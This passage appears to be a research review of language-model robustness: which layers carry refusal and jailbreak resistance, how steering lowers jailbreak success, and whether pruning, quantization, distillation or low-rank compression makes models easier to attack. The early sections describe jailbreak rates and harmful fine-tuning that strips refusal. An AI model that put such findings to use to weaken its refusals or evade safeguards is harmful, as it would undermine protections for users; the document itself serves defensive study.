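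A steering experiment tested whether patching had found good places to intervene. Steering added a vector to the residual stream that points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones and pushes the model to refuse. In Gemma after Ra-SFT, steering at blocks 22 to 26, where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, cut jailbreak success from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the five blocks with the largest patching effects only cut it from 38.0% to 32.8%. In Qwen3 after SFT, steering where the prompts differed most cut jailbreak success from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 59% to 30%. Steering at the blocks with the largest patching effects cut jailbreak success from 31.2% to 20.4% and left accuracy intact. These are single runs on 250 jailbreak prompts, but they suggest that the block with the largest patching effect isn't necessarily the best one to change.

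### Methods, models or definitions?

Differences between models can't explain most of the disagreement, because it persists across nearly identical models. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a 32-block design.

| Model | Study | Test | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Li and colleagues | Scaling weights | 6–14 |
| Llama-2 7B | Zhao and colleagues | Removing blocks | 4–6 |
| Llama-2 7B | Gao and colleagues | Limiting extreme activations | 2 and 12 |
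| Llama-3-8B | Li and colleagues | Scaling weights | 6–12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zong and colleagues | Copying MLP weights | 8–11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lee and colleagues | Restoring hidden states after harmful training | 15–17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nguyen and colleagues | Patching harmless hidden states into harmful prompts | Late blocks, such as 29–31 |

Li and colleagues overstate the disagreement over Llama-2 when they write that their range of blocks and that of Zhao and colleagues "differ entirely". Both ranges include block 6, though the two studies' block numbering may differ by one. Sample size doesn't explain the remaining difference, since both studies used about 100 harmful prompts to find their blocks.

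The methods differ most in how they define the location of resistance. Scaling and removal test which layers refusal needs, copying weights tests which layers are enough to produce it, and patching a late hidden state tests where the decision has already formed. Early blocks might process the request, middle blocks detect harm, and late blocks determine the wording of the reply, in which case each test would find a different stage.

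*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two components of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. One has an effect from block 9 onwards, the other only from block 20. Removing the second component at block 31 also changed the model's wording, from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings about the danger.

The size of the patch also affects the results. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched single attention heads in a Llama model, which only occasionally turned refusals of harmless prompts into answers, always with heads in late blocks. Steering the whole residual stream at block 30 cut such refusals from 55% to about 18%. A study that patched only single heads might have concluded that refusal has hardly any location.

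### Overlap with the layers for altered text

In Llama-3-8B, tests on altered mathematics problems pointed to roughly the first eight blocks, while the safety layers are blocks 6 to 12. The two ranges overlap slightly, but they come from different tests, so we can't yet conclude much from either the overlap or the difference between them.

Module types are even harder to compare. Refusal seems to depend more on MLPs than on attention, which is compatible with the high attribution sensitivity of down_proj in LLaMA-2. But Zong and colleagues moved gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj together, so their result doesn't single out down_proj. They never copied the token embedding, the most sensitive module type under word swaps, and still transferred most of the refusals in one pair.

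Resistance to jailbreaks probably depends on different layers from robustness to reworded or misspelled text, because a model learns to read reworded sentences mainly during pretraining and to refuse mainly in later training. A base model can classify film reviews well without refusing any requests. The failures also differ, since a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply. Harmful training almost eliminated refusal in Lee and colleagues' models, but a classifier fitted to the original model's activations could still separate harmful from harmless prompts in the damaged models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs refusal most in middle to late layers, well after the blocks that matter most for misspelled text.

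A model needs both skills when an attacker disguises the spelling of a harmful request, because it has to read the text before it can refuse. Nguyen and colleagues found that after ORPO training, Qwen3-8B still complied with 18% of requests in one such format, but resisted role-play and similar framing much better. They used only 60 prompts of each kind, but tests like this are the natural place to look for layers that both skills use.

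The attribution ranking for LLaMA-2 can't show whether resistance to jailbreaks sits in particular layers, because it used no harmful requests. Six of its eight models also hadn't gone through Meta's safety training, so they had little refusal behavior to locate.

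## Does compression make a language model easier to attack?

Compression can make a language model easier to attack, depending on the method and how much is removed. Light low-rank factorization left LLaMA-2 13B about as robust as before on film reviews. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, made a model for analysing code far easier to fool without changing its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some of the most encouraging results come from compressed models that can hardly do the task even without an attack.

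### Smaller drops after low-rank factorization

Asante and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2 13B with three low-rank methods. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and keeps only the strongest. FWSVD does the same but gives priority to the more important weights, and Basel chooses directions by their usefulness for a task. The number after each name below is the percentage of parameters kept, so SVD-50 is about the size of a 7B model. These are the accuracy drops under attack, in percentage points:

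| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 13B, uncompressed | 18.78 | 37.51 | 6.80 |
| SVD-70 | 17.32 | 16.42 | 2.33 |
| FWSVD-70 | 15.39 | 5.57 | 25.47 |
| Basel-70 | 3.48 | 5.63 | 18.20 |
| SVD-50 | 19.62 | 9.94 | −3.24 |
| FWSVD-50 | 30.16 | 13.59 | 22.90 |
| Basel-50 | 13.46 | 11.21 | 6.37 |

The study also includes versions that keep only 30% of the parameters. All nine compressed models lost fewer points than Base 13B on QQP, and seven did on SST-2, but only three did on MNLI. Asante and colleagues conclude that low-rank compression generally preserves robustness and often improves it.

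The change in Qwen2.5 7B is more dramatic. The uncompressed model lost 21.9 points on SST-2, 63.4 on QQP and 23.7 on MNLI, while its SVD-50 version lost 0.015, 0.020 and 2.33. (The first two figures may be fractions, meaning 1.5 and 2 points, but they are small either way.)

This result is hard to interpret because the study doesn't give the compressed Qwen model's clean accuracy. The original model's accuracy dropped by 63.4 points under attack, so it was at most 36.6%. A model that guessed at random would score higher, at about 50%, and its accuracy wouldn't drop under attack.

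### Clean accuracy behind the drops

An earlier version of the paper gives clean accuracy for the compressed LLaMA-2 models. The SVD-50 model, which appeared to gain on MNLI, answered 2.2% of the clean questions and 5.4% of the attacked ones correctly. Both scores are far below chance, so the model probably rarely gave a usable label.

On QQP, the compressed models answered at most 36% of the clean questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for Base 13B. Under attack, they all scored below 21%, while Base 13B scored 36.3%. Their accuracy fell less than Base 13B's because compression had already made them worse at the task.

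SST-2 offers a fairer test, because several of the compressed models could still do the task:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 13B | 92.9% | 74.1% | 18.8 | 56% |
| FWSVD-70 | 90.2% | 74.8% | 15.4 | 62% |
| SVD-70 | 89.4% | 72.1% | 17.3 | 56% |
| Basel-70 | 78.0% | 74.5% | 3.5 | 88% |
| Basel-50 | 81.7% | 68.2% | 13.5 | 58% |
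| SVD-50 | 73.0% | 53.4% | 19.6 | 15% |
| FWSVD-50 | 62.6% | 32.5% | 30.2 | None |

The last column subtracts 50 points, the score from guessing, from both accuracies before dividing one by the other. With 70% of the parameters kept, all three methods left accuracy under attack within about two points of the original. With 50% kept, the results depended on the method. SVD-50 did little better than guessing under attack, but comparing only the drops in accuracy would make it look nearly as robust as Base 13B.

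It is also unclear which model these compressed models should be compared with. The earlier version of the paper compares them with a model labelled Base 13B, but that model's six accuracies all match those listed elsewhere in the paper for the 13B model fine-tuned on mathematics. Either the label is wrong or Asante and colleagues compressed the mathematics-tuned model. The choice of baseline reverses some of the results. On QQP, SVD-50 loses 27.6 points fewer than Base 13B but 3.2 points more than the mathematics-tuned model. On MNLI, FWSVD-50 loses 16.1 points more than Base 13B but 1.7 points fewer than the mathematics-tuned model.

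Clean accuracy also affects how to interpret the moral-judgement test, in which the prompt told models to be immoral. Base 13B labelled 22.3% of immoral acts "not wrong", compared with 0.63% for FWSVD-70, and six of the nine compressed models refused to answer. Asante and colleagues suggest that compression filters out misleading features. But on ordinary moral questions without worked examples, FWSVD-70 scored 0.9% and those six models scored 0.05% or less, compared with 46.0% for Base 13B. Of the compressed models, only SVD-70 answered a fair share correctly (36.4%), and it was much easier to mislead than the original, labelling 56.4% of immoral acts "not wrong".

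### Does a lower condition number explain the gains?

Asante and colleagues also explain the smaller drops mathematically. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. When this number is high, a small relative change in the input can cause a large relative change in the output. Low-rank compression removes the smallest singular values, which should lower the condition number and make the model more stable.

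Low-rank compression lowers a matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, only if zeros are left out. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, so its condition number is 100. Keeping only the top two replaces the matrix with the product of two smaller ones. This product has the same shape as the original, but its third and fourth singular values are zero. The condition number is 10/5 = 2 if the zeros are left out and infinite if they are counted.

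Leaving them out is a standard choice. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, which Asante and colleagues cite, define the condition number as

cond(W) = ‖W‖ · ‖W⁺‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores zeros. However, the resulting ratio describes only inputs that lie entirely along the directions that were kept, and real inputs usually have some part along the others.

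Suppose the input in the example has a size of 10 along the third direction, which the matrix turns into an output of 10. An attacker adds 0.5 along the first direction, which becomes 5. The signal is twice as large as the disturbance before compression, but compression removes the signal and leaves the disturbance at 5. If the attacker had pushed along the fourth direction instead, compression would have removed the attack. So truncation can help or hurt, depending on where the signal and the attack lie, which the condition number doesn't measure. The largest singular value limits how much the matrix can magnify any disturbance, and compression leaves it at 10.

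The argument is also hard to extend from one matrix to a transformer. Savostianova and colleagues prove that a network's condition number is at most the product of its matrices' condition numbers and a factor for the activation functions. But the proof covers networks in which each layer feeds only the next. A transformer adds the output of matrices such as down_proj to the residual stream, so information that one matrix discards can still reach later blocks.

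Savostianova and colleagues found that low-rank networks tend to be less robust. When they trained a small image classifier with three low-rank methods that removed 80% of its parameters, the condition numbers of its layers rose sharply. They argue that the remaining singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. To prevent this, they keep the singular values within a narrow band during training. Their finding doesn't directly contradict the LLaMA-2 results, because truncating a trained matrix doesn't make its remaining singular values grow, though training the model further after compression could.

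### Why a compressible network can be fragile

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed argument that compression and robustness conflict. A matrix is easy to compress if a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest. The matrix then magnifies any disturbance along the directions that correspond to those large values, and an attacker can look for such disturbances.

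Two matrices with singular values of (5, 5, 5, 5) and (9.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) have the same overall size, about 10, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The second is much easier to compress because one direction holds nearly all its strength, but it can magnify a disturbance by up to 9.9 times, compared with 5 times for the first.

The general result limits the largest singular value:

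‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

Here ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value, ‖W‖_F is the overall size and h is the width of the matrix. Compression would keep the k largest singular values. ε is the remaining singular values' share of the sum of all singular values, and β measures how unequal the top k are, with 0 meaning equal. The limit is 5 for the first matrix above, with k = 4, and 16.1 for the second, with k = 1.

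Barsbey and colleagues multiply these limits across the layers, with a correction for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up. This gives a limit L̂ on how much the network can magnify a disturbance before its final classifier. For two labels, it follows that

loss under attack ≤ clean loss + δ · L̂ · ‖C‖

where δ is the size of the attack and C holds the final classifier's weights. A higher limit allows more damage but doesn't prove that it will occur. In a small network with two hidden layers, however, the limit tracked the measured gap between attacked and clean loss closely as the rank of the layers varied, with a correlation of 0.947.

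They then trained image models to be more or less compressible and attacked them. In one experiment, they held the overall size of a layer fixed and penalised the sum of its singular values. The more compressible networks kept their accuracy under heavier truncation but were much easier to attack. The attacks also lined up more closely with the strongest directions, as the theory predicts. Compressible versions of larger models, including a vision transformer, were less robust too. The effect persisted when they trained a model on attacked images and when they reused a frozen, trained network for another task. They reported accuracy under attack both by itself and as a share of clean accuracy, so a fall in clean accuracy can't explain the result.

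This theory and the LLaMA-2 results conflict less than they appear to. Truncating a trained matrix leaves its largest singular value unchanged, so the compressed model keeps the original's weaknesses instead of gaining new ones. The extra fragility comes from making a model compressible in the first place. Attacks on images also differ from attacks on text. An image attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction the network magnifies most, but an attacker who swaps words has to choose from a limited set of synonyms, and it's possible that none of them shifts the input in that direction.

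### Pruning, quantization and distillation

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong and colleagues, was an early test of pruned and quantized language models on the DecodingTrust framework. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Hong and colleagues found that the effects of compression vary significantly between qualities such as fairness, toxicity and robustness. *LLMCBench* (2024) gave quantized models combined trustworthiness scores above 95, while the best pruning method scored 94 and methods that remove individual weights scored below 90. These combined scores don't show how compression affected robustness alone.

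Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the main weakness of the low-rank comparison. They studied CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, three small models for analysing program code. They chose pruned and quantized versions that had lost no more than 5% of their performance, and attacked only inputs that the model had answered correctly before the attack. Each of the four attacks renames variables, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. They measured the attack success rate, the share of these inputs for which the attack changes the model's answer.

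Distilling CodeBERT from 476 MB to 22 MB made it much easier to attack, although its accuracy stayed the same on two tasks. Both versions were 96% accurate at deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, but the attacks succeeded against the original 16% to 24% of the time and against the distilled model 95% to 97% of the time. Both were 98% accurate at finding security flaws, but the success rate of one attack rose from 7.6% to 56.9% after distillation.

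Pruned models resisted an attack better than the original in only 12% of 36 comparisons, and quantized models in 22%. The quantization figure is doubtful because Awal and colleagues show the uncompressed models in separate charts for pruning and quantization, and several of their success rates differ by exactly 10 or 20 points between the charts. For example, one attack's success rate against the uncompressed CodeBERT on security flaws is 67.6% in one chart and 47.6% in the other. If the pruning chart is right, quantized models did better than the originals in 42% of comparisons. The discrepancy hardly affects the result for pruning, and the distilled models do worse in all eight comparisons whichever chart is right.

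The effect of quantization also varied between models. On security flaws, it raised the success rate of the attack ALERT against CodeBERT from 7.6% to 37.4%, but the rate against CodeGPT changed only from 7.6% to 7.3%. The average effect of a compression method is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular model.

### What compression breaks first

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) didn't test attacks, but its results help explain why accuracy drops can mislead. Wang and Bagci used seven methods to damage eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Four of the methods were random, such as adding noise or removing blocks. The others were the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ.

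Their score corrects for guessing:

c(d) = (a(d) − κ) / (a(0) − κ)

Here a(d) is the accuracy after damage d, a(0) is the accuracy of the intact model, and κ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Each task's score then falls roughly as

c(d) ≈ exp(−n · h(d))

where h(d) is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility. At a strength of 0.5, a task with n = 1 keeps 61% of its score and a task with n = 2 keeps 37%.

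Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under random damage as under compression, with a median correlation of 0.875. Tasks failed earlier when the intact model preferred the right answer by a smaller margin. The shared order did not carry over from one model to another under GPTQ, and it did not hold for long answers such as step-by-step reasoning.

Under random damage, tasks that required the model to write the answer twice were also about eight times as fragile as tasks that let it choose from a list. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors on the write-twice tasks broke the required template, and 79% of those responses still contained the right answer. The tests did not include low-rank factorization, but a similar failure could explain why some compressed LLaMA-2 models score far below chance.

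These results also suggest that a lower attack success rate may not mean a more robust model. If Wang and Bagci are right that compression first removes a model's least secure answers, it may remove the ones that are easiest to attack. Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews correctly, and an attack changes its answer on the 40 with the smallest margins. If the compressed model misclassifies those same 40 reviews even without an attack, and the attack changes none of its 60 correct answers, the accuracy drop falls from 40 points to zero and the attack success rate falls from 40% to zero. But compression has added no robustness, because both models classify the same 60 reviews correctly under attack.

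Two models with similar clean accuracy may answer somewhat different questions correctly. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* cites an earlier finding that quantization can flip 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while total accuracy falls by less than 2%. Comparing attack success only on questions that both models answer correctly before the attack removes this effect.

### Which results really conflict?

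The low-rank and code-model studies reach opposite conclusions, but they measure different things. A model that has stopped working can show only a small accuracy drop under attack, whereas Awal and colleagues excluded models that had lost much of their accuracy. The compression methods and models also differ, so both results could be correct.

The model that the attacks target also matters. Awal and colleagues attacked each compressed model directly, while Asante and colleagues used AdvGLUE++, whose attacks targeted other models. Compression could weaken those attacks by making LLaMA-2 respond less like the models they targeted. An attacker who targeted the compressed model itself might do just as well as before compression.

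The disagreement over condition numbers is more substantial. Asante and colleagues expect low-rank compression to improve stability, but the work they cite found that low-rank training reduced it. Directly attacking LLaMA-2 before and after SVD-70 would be a good test, since the compressed model keeps most of its clean accuracy on SST-2. Measuring how much of each attack's effect lies along the removed directions would then show whether truncation filters it out.

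## Can layer scores decide which parts to compress?

Many compression methods use layer scores to decide how much to remove from each layer, but most of those scores measure performance on clean text. No one appears to have used an adversarial attribution score to set a language model's compression rates and then attacked the compressed model. Researchers have tried something similar in image models, where the scores helped a little and retraining on attacked images helped far more.

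### From a score to a budget

Suppose an engineer wants to remove 30% of the weights from a model with three equally large blocks. A common recipe inverts each block's score, so that important blocks lose less, and rescales the results to fit the budget:

p_i = N · r · (1/s_i) / Σ_j (1/s_j)

Here s_i is the score of block i, p_i is the share of its weights to remove, N is the number of blocks and r is the overall share to remove. If accuracy scores and robustness scores disagree, the recipe gives quite different models:

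| Block | Accuracy score | Robustness score | Removed, by accuracy | Removed, by robustness | Removed, by the sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 51% | 13% | 26% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 26% | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 13% | 26% | 21% |

Block 1 matters least for accuracy and most for robustness, so allocating compression by accuracy removes half its weights, while allocating it by robustness removes about an eighth.

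Inverting the scores is the best choice if removing a share p of the weights in a block with score s does damage of ½ · s · p², and if damage adds up across blocks. Each further cut to a block then does more damage than the last, so the total is lowest when a further small cut would do the same damage in every block. This happens when s_i · p_i is the same for every block, which makes each rate p_i proportional to 1/s_i.

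Under these assumptions, the accuracy allocation does 0.58 units of damage to robustness, compared with 0.23 for the robustness allocation and 0.32 for removing 30% from every block. Even a good accuracy ranking can therefore leave a model easier to attack than no ranking would. Adding the two scores avoids this but improves little on equal rates. It does 0.31 units of damage to accuracy and 0.27 to robustness, while equal rates do 0.32 to each.

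For low-rank factorization, the share of weights kept determines the rank. At rank 2,048, the two factors of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix hold as many numbers as the original. Keeping 49%, 74% and 87% of the weights in three such matrices, as the accuracy scores suggest, therefore means using ranks of about 995, 1,521 and 1,785.

Quantization needs a different rule because each extra bit halves the rounding error, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. If damage is proportional to the score times the squared error, a block should get one more bit than another only when its score is four times as high. With an average of 4 bits, the accuracy scores above give 3.5, 4 and 4.5 bits, which the engineer has to round to widths the hardware supports.

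*Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) scores each layer by its average gradient size and, to preserve accuracy, prunes low-scoring layers more heavily. Gradients generally shrink with depth, so the method removes more from later layers.

### Precedents from image models

The idea of scoring layers by their importance under attack comes from image classifiers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, defined Module Robust Criticality, where a module is a single layer of the network. They studied networks that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The score is the largest rise in adversarial loss that a limited change to one module's weights can cause:

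MRC_i = max R(θ_i + Δ) − R(θ_i), over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε · ‖θ_i‖

R is the loss when an attacker alters each image in the most harmful way allowed, θ_i is the module's weights, and ε limits how much those weights can change, usually to 10% of their norm. Tying the limit to the norm makes modules with large and small weights comparable.

Because the score is a maximum, it also gives a bound. For any new weights θ_i′ within the limit,

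R(θ_i′) − R(θ_i) ≤ MRC_i

Zhu and colleagues used the bound for fine-tuning, but it applies equally to light pruning. If a module's weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest 26% of them already changes the module by 10% of its norm.

Finding the true maximum requires optimizing the attack and the weight change together, which takes a lot of computing. Zhu and colleagues instead attacked the images once, kept them fixed, and changed the weights by gradient ascent, which uses the gradient to raise the loss. This can underestimate the maximum, so the bound doesn't strictly hold for the scores they computed.

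The scores varied widely between modules. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the worst change to one module raised the loss by 0.09 and cut accuracy under attack by 2.9 points. The worst change to another raised the loss by 12.94 and cut accuracy under attack by 53 points, leaving almost none.

Zhu and colleagues used the scores to choose a module to fine-tune on clean images. Fine-tuning the least critical module raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.4% and left accuracy under attack at 53.7%. Fine-tuning the most critical one gave the same clean accuracy but 52.5% under attack. But fine-tuning the two least critical modules together also lowered accuracy under attack to 52.5%. Zhu and colleagues explain that each score holds only if all the other modules stay fixed. This seriously limits the scores' use for compression, which usually changes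 nearly every layer.

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, turned almost the same score into pruning rates. Their method works as follows:

1. Attack the training images and record the network's loss on them.
2. Take one layer at a time, freeze the rest, and use gradient ascent on its weights to raise this loss, within a limit on the size of the change. The rise is the layer's Module Robustness Sensitivity.
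3. Invert the scores to get a pruning rate for each layer, up to a maximum rate.
4. Within each layer, remove the channels that a separate criterion, such as the size of their weights, ranks lowest.
5. Attack the pruned network again and fine-tune it on clean and attacked images.

The published formula for step 3 leaves out the factor N. Without that factor, the average amount removed in the three-block example would be 10% instead of 30%, so anyone who reuses the formula has to put N back.

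At the heaviest pruning on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pruned with the new method kept 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, compared with 44.3% for the best rival method. For VGG-16, the figures were 48.3% and 42.1%. These comparisons somewhat favor the new method because its two networks reached only 84.4% and 88.7% sparsity, short of the 90% target. For lighter pruning, the paper gives the same percentages as sparsity in one place and as savings in computation in another, so it isn't clear how many weights the networks kept. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a rival was slightly ahead for ResNet-18 at the middle level of pruning.

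### Fine-tuning mattered more than the pruning criterion

Bai and colleagues found that the choice of criterion in step 4 made little difference once they fine-tuned the network on attacked images. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 48.8% when they removed channels by weight size, 48.8% with a Taylor score and 48.0% with a third criterion. The largest gap in the four such comparisons was about 2 points, whereas changing the type of adversarial training moved ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 30.5% to 52.0%.

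This result concerns which channels to remove within a layer, not how many to remove from each layer. Their experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, comes closer to testing the layer rates. These are the results for a ResNet-50, with channels chosen by a Taylor score:

| Method | Computation removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 57.0% | 7.5% |
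| Adversarial fine-tuning | 74.8% | 57.5% | 21.3% |
| Layer scores and adversarial fine-tuning | 72.6% | 59.6% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.0% | 56.3% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 84.0% | 55.6% | 19.3% |
| Layer scores and adversarial fine-tuning | 88.8% | 56.0% | 20.8% |

Adversarial fine-tuning added 11 to 14 points, and the layer scores added another 1.5 to 4. The 4-point gain is partly due to lighter pruning. The 1.5-point gain is more convincing, because that network had more of its computation removed than the network it was compared with. The value of the layer scores is uncertain without a comparison between networks that use the same amount of computation.

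Other work has used adversarial scores at different scales. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022) scores individual parameters with second derivatives of the adversarial loss and prunes the ones that matter least for robustness. *GRAPE* (2026) instead grows a network during adversarial training and uses a score to decide which residual blocks get the new capacity. This improved accuracy under attack with nearly the same computation.

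### Robust pruning of BERT without a layer ranking

The best evidence that pruning can preserve robustness in a language model comes from a method that doesn't rank layers. In *Towards Robust Pruning*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2023) removed the same share of weights from every layer of BERT and focused on repairing the damage.

They began by making the full model more robust. They fine-tuned several copies with different settings, ordered them by accuracy under attack, and averaged the weights of the copies that helped. They then pruned this averaged model from the first layer to the last. Within a layer, they repeatedly removed the weight with the smallest value of

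w_p² / [H⁻¹]_pp

where w_p is the weight and H = XXᵀ is computed from the layer's inputs X. This estimates how much the layer's output would change if the other weights adjusted to compensate, and after each removal the method makes that adjustment.

The important step comes between layers. Pruning one layer changes the input to the next, so the next layer's original weights are no longer the best ones for reproducing its original output. Before pruning it, Li and colleagues refitted its weights by least squares:

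W̄ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹ X̂ᵀY

Here X̂ is the input from the pruned layers below and Y is the layer's output in the full model. Each layer thus corrects some of the error it receives. The procedure needs only a small set of texts and no retraining after pruning.

These are the results on SST-2, with TextFooler as the attack:

| Model | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
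| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 92.3% | 12.7% |
| Averaged model | 0% | 91.4% | 30.4% |
| Layer-by-layer correction | 30% | 90.2% | 42.3% |
| Layer-by-layer correction | 50% | 88.3% | 43.1% |
| Layer-by-layer correction | 87.5% | 85.6% | 37.6% |
| Iterative pruning with adversarial training | 50% | 92.4% | 7.9% |

With half its weights removed, the model was more accurate under attack than the full model. Clean accuracy stayed at 88%, so this isn't the false robustness of a model that has stopped working. With 50% of the weights removed, accuracy under attack also held steady at 48.5% on news articles and rose from 44.4% to 53.2% on longer film reviews. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to a regularizing effect of sparsity, but they didn't test this explanation.

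The last row of the table also limits how far the image results apply to language models. Adversarial training rescued pruned image classifiers but did little for pruned BERT, even though the pruning began from the same averaged model. Li and colleagues suspect this is because text consists of discrete tokens and because ordinary pruning destroys knowledge from pretraining. If they are right, choosing what to prune and how could matter more in language models than it did for Bai and colleagues.

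A robustness ranking would therefore need to beat equal rates combined with good error correction, and not merely equal rates with crude pruning.

### Rankings for accuracy

Recent work on larger language models has mostly ranked whole blocks by their importance for ordinary text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GradMAP*, take the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight matrix in a block, add up the sizes of these gradients, and average over 128 short Wikipedia passages:

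s_i = average over texts of Σ_W ‖∂ℓ/∂W‖₂

The method removes the block with the lowest score, recomputes all the scores, and repeats. Afterwards, it finds the block whose average output has shifted most and multiplies that block's down_proj matrix by a small correction matrix, fitted to reverse the shift.

When Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-2 7B, average accuracy on seven question-answering tasks fell from 66.8% to 56.1% without the correction and to 58.6% with it. SLEB, which directly measures the effect of removing each block, reached 56.0% but took 802 seconds, compared with 123 for the gradient score. The gradient score therefore saved time without losing accuracy relative to SLEB, at least on clean text, but they did not test either method under attack.

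Accuracy was six points lower, at 50.1%, when they scored the blocks once and removed the lowest-ranked ones together instead of recomputing the scores after each removal. Asante and colleagues' attribution sensitivity is also computed once, on the intact model, so a compression method based on it could have the same problem.

### The effects of removing blocks do not simply add up

Even repeated scoring can miss the best choice. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed blocks from a language model and measured its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

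| Blocks removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.985 |
| 10 | 14.992 |
| 11 | 15.015 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.454 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.428 |

Removing block 27 or block 10 alone does the least damage, but removing 10 and 11 together does less damage than removing 27 and 10. Block 10 still scores as the best next choice after 27 is removed, so a step-by-step search doesn't find the better pair. The difference in this example is tiny, but such interactions can accumulate as more blocks are removed.

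To account for them, Ding and colleagues averaged each block's contribution over many combinations of other blocks. This average is the Shapley value, the method from economics that can also divide credit among a model's inputs. With 32 blocks there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so they measured 8,000 and trained a small network to predict the rest. Its predictions were accurate when the number of removed blocks was similar to that in its training data (R² of about 0.94), but poor when many more were removed (0.25).

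The benefit grew with the amount of pruning. With three of LLaMA-2 7B's 32 blocks removed, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.7, slightly worse than SLEB's 14.2. With twelve removed, it was 38.1, compared with SLEB's 58.1.

Ding and colleagues also tested the pruned models on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. The pruned models scored 36.7% on the first round of questions and 36.6% on the third. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so these scores provide almost no evidence about robustness. ANLI's questions are also fixed, so they don't attack the pruned model itself. But the same procedure could use accuracy under attack instead of perplexity to produce a robustness ranking that accounts for interactions without gradients.

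*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why importance scores mislead. When the study injected disturbances as large as those from pruning, later layers absorbed part of them, though how much varied widely. If later layers absorb a layer's errors, that layer can tolerate more pruning than its score suggests. Adjusting existing allocation methods to account for this improved results in several models.

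### Pruning more with depth

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, found that the layers that show the most damage may not be the ones to protect. They tested how well sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret, still worked after pruning. The "robustness" in the paper's subtitle refers to this, not to resistance to adversarial attacks.

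Of Gemma-2-2B's 26 blocks, the tools deteriorated most in blocks 9 to 17. Yet when Gupte and colleagues measured each block separately, pruning disturbed the activations least in those blocks. They concluded that the damage had built up from earlier blocks, so they reduced pruning in the early blocks instead of the middle ones. Their schedule removes 20% of the weights in the first block, increases that share steadily to 60% by about the middle of the network, and keeps it there, for an average of 50%.

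Compared with removing 50% everywhere, this schedule lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with the pruning method Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. The improvement is large, but even a perplexity of 98 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 98 equally likely tokens. Gupte and colleagues call the result preliminary because they tested only one model and did not compare the schedule with other ways of varying the rate.

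The same reasoning applies to attacks. If late blocks have high attribution sensitivity because earlier blocks pass a disturbance on to them, protecting the late blocks could leave the cause untouched. Sparing early blocks from compression is also a strong alternative to any robustness ranking, because it needs no attacked text and would protect the blocks where restoring clean activity corrected the most answers in Llama-3-8B.

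### The experiment that is missing

The closest work on a language model prunes it for a different purpose, which is to generate attacks with less compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses a score based on activations and gradients to prune MLP neurons in Pythia-1.4B, then trains the full model on attacks generated with the pruned one. Attacks generated after removing 25% of the neurons were still effective against the full model, and keeping MLP neurons in early and middle blocks seemed to matter most. The study measured whether attacks on the pruned model transferred to the full one, so a good result meant that the pruned model had kept the full model's weaknesses.

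A direct test of robustness scores could use LLaMA-2 7B or a newer model of similar size, fine-tuned until it classifies clean film reviews well:

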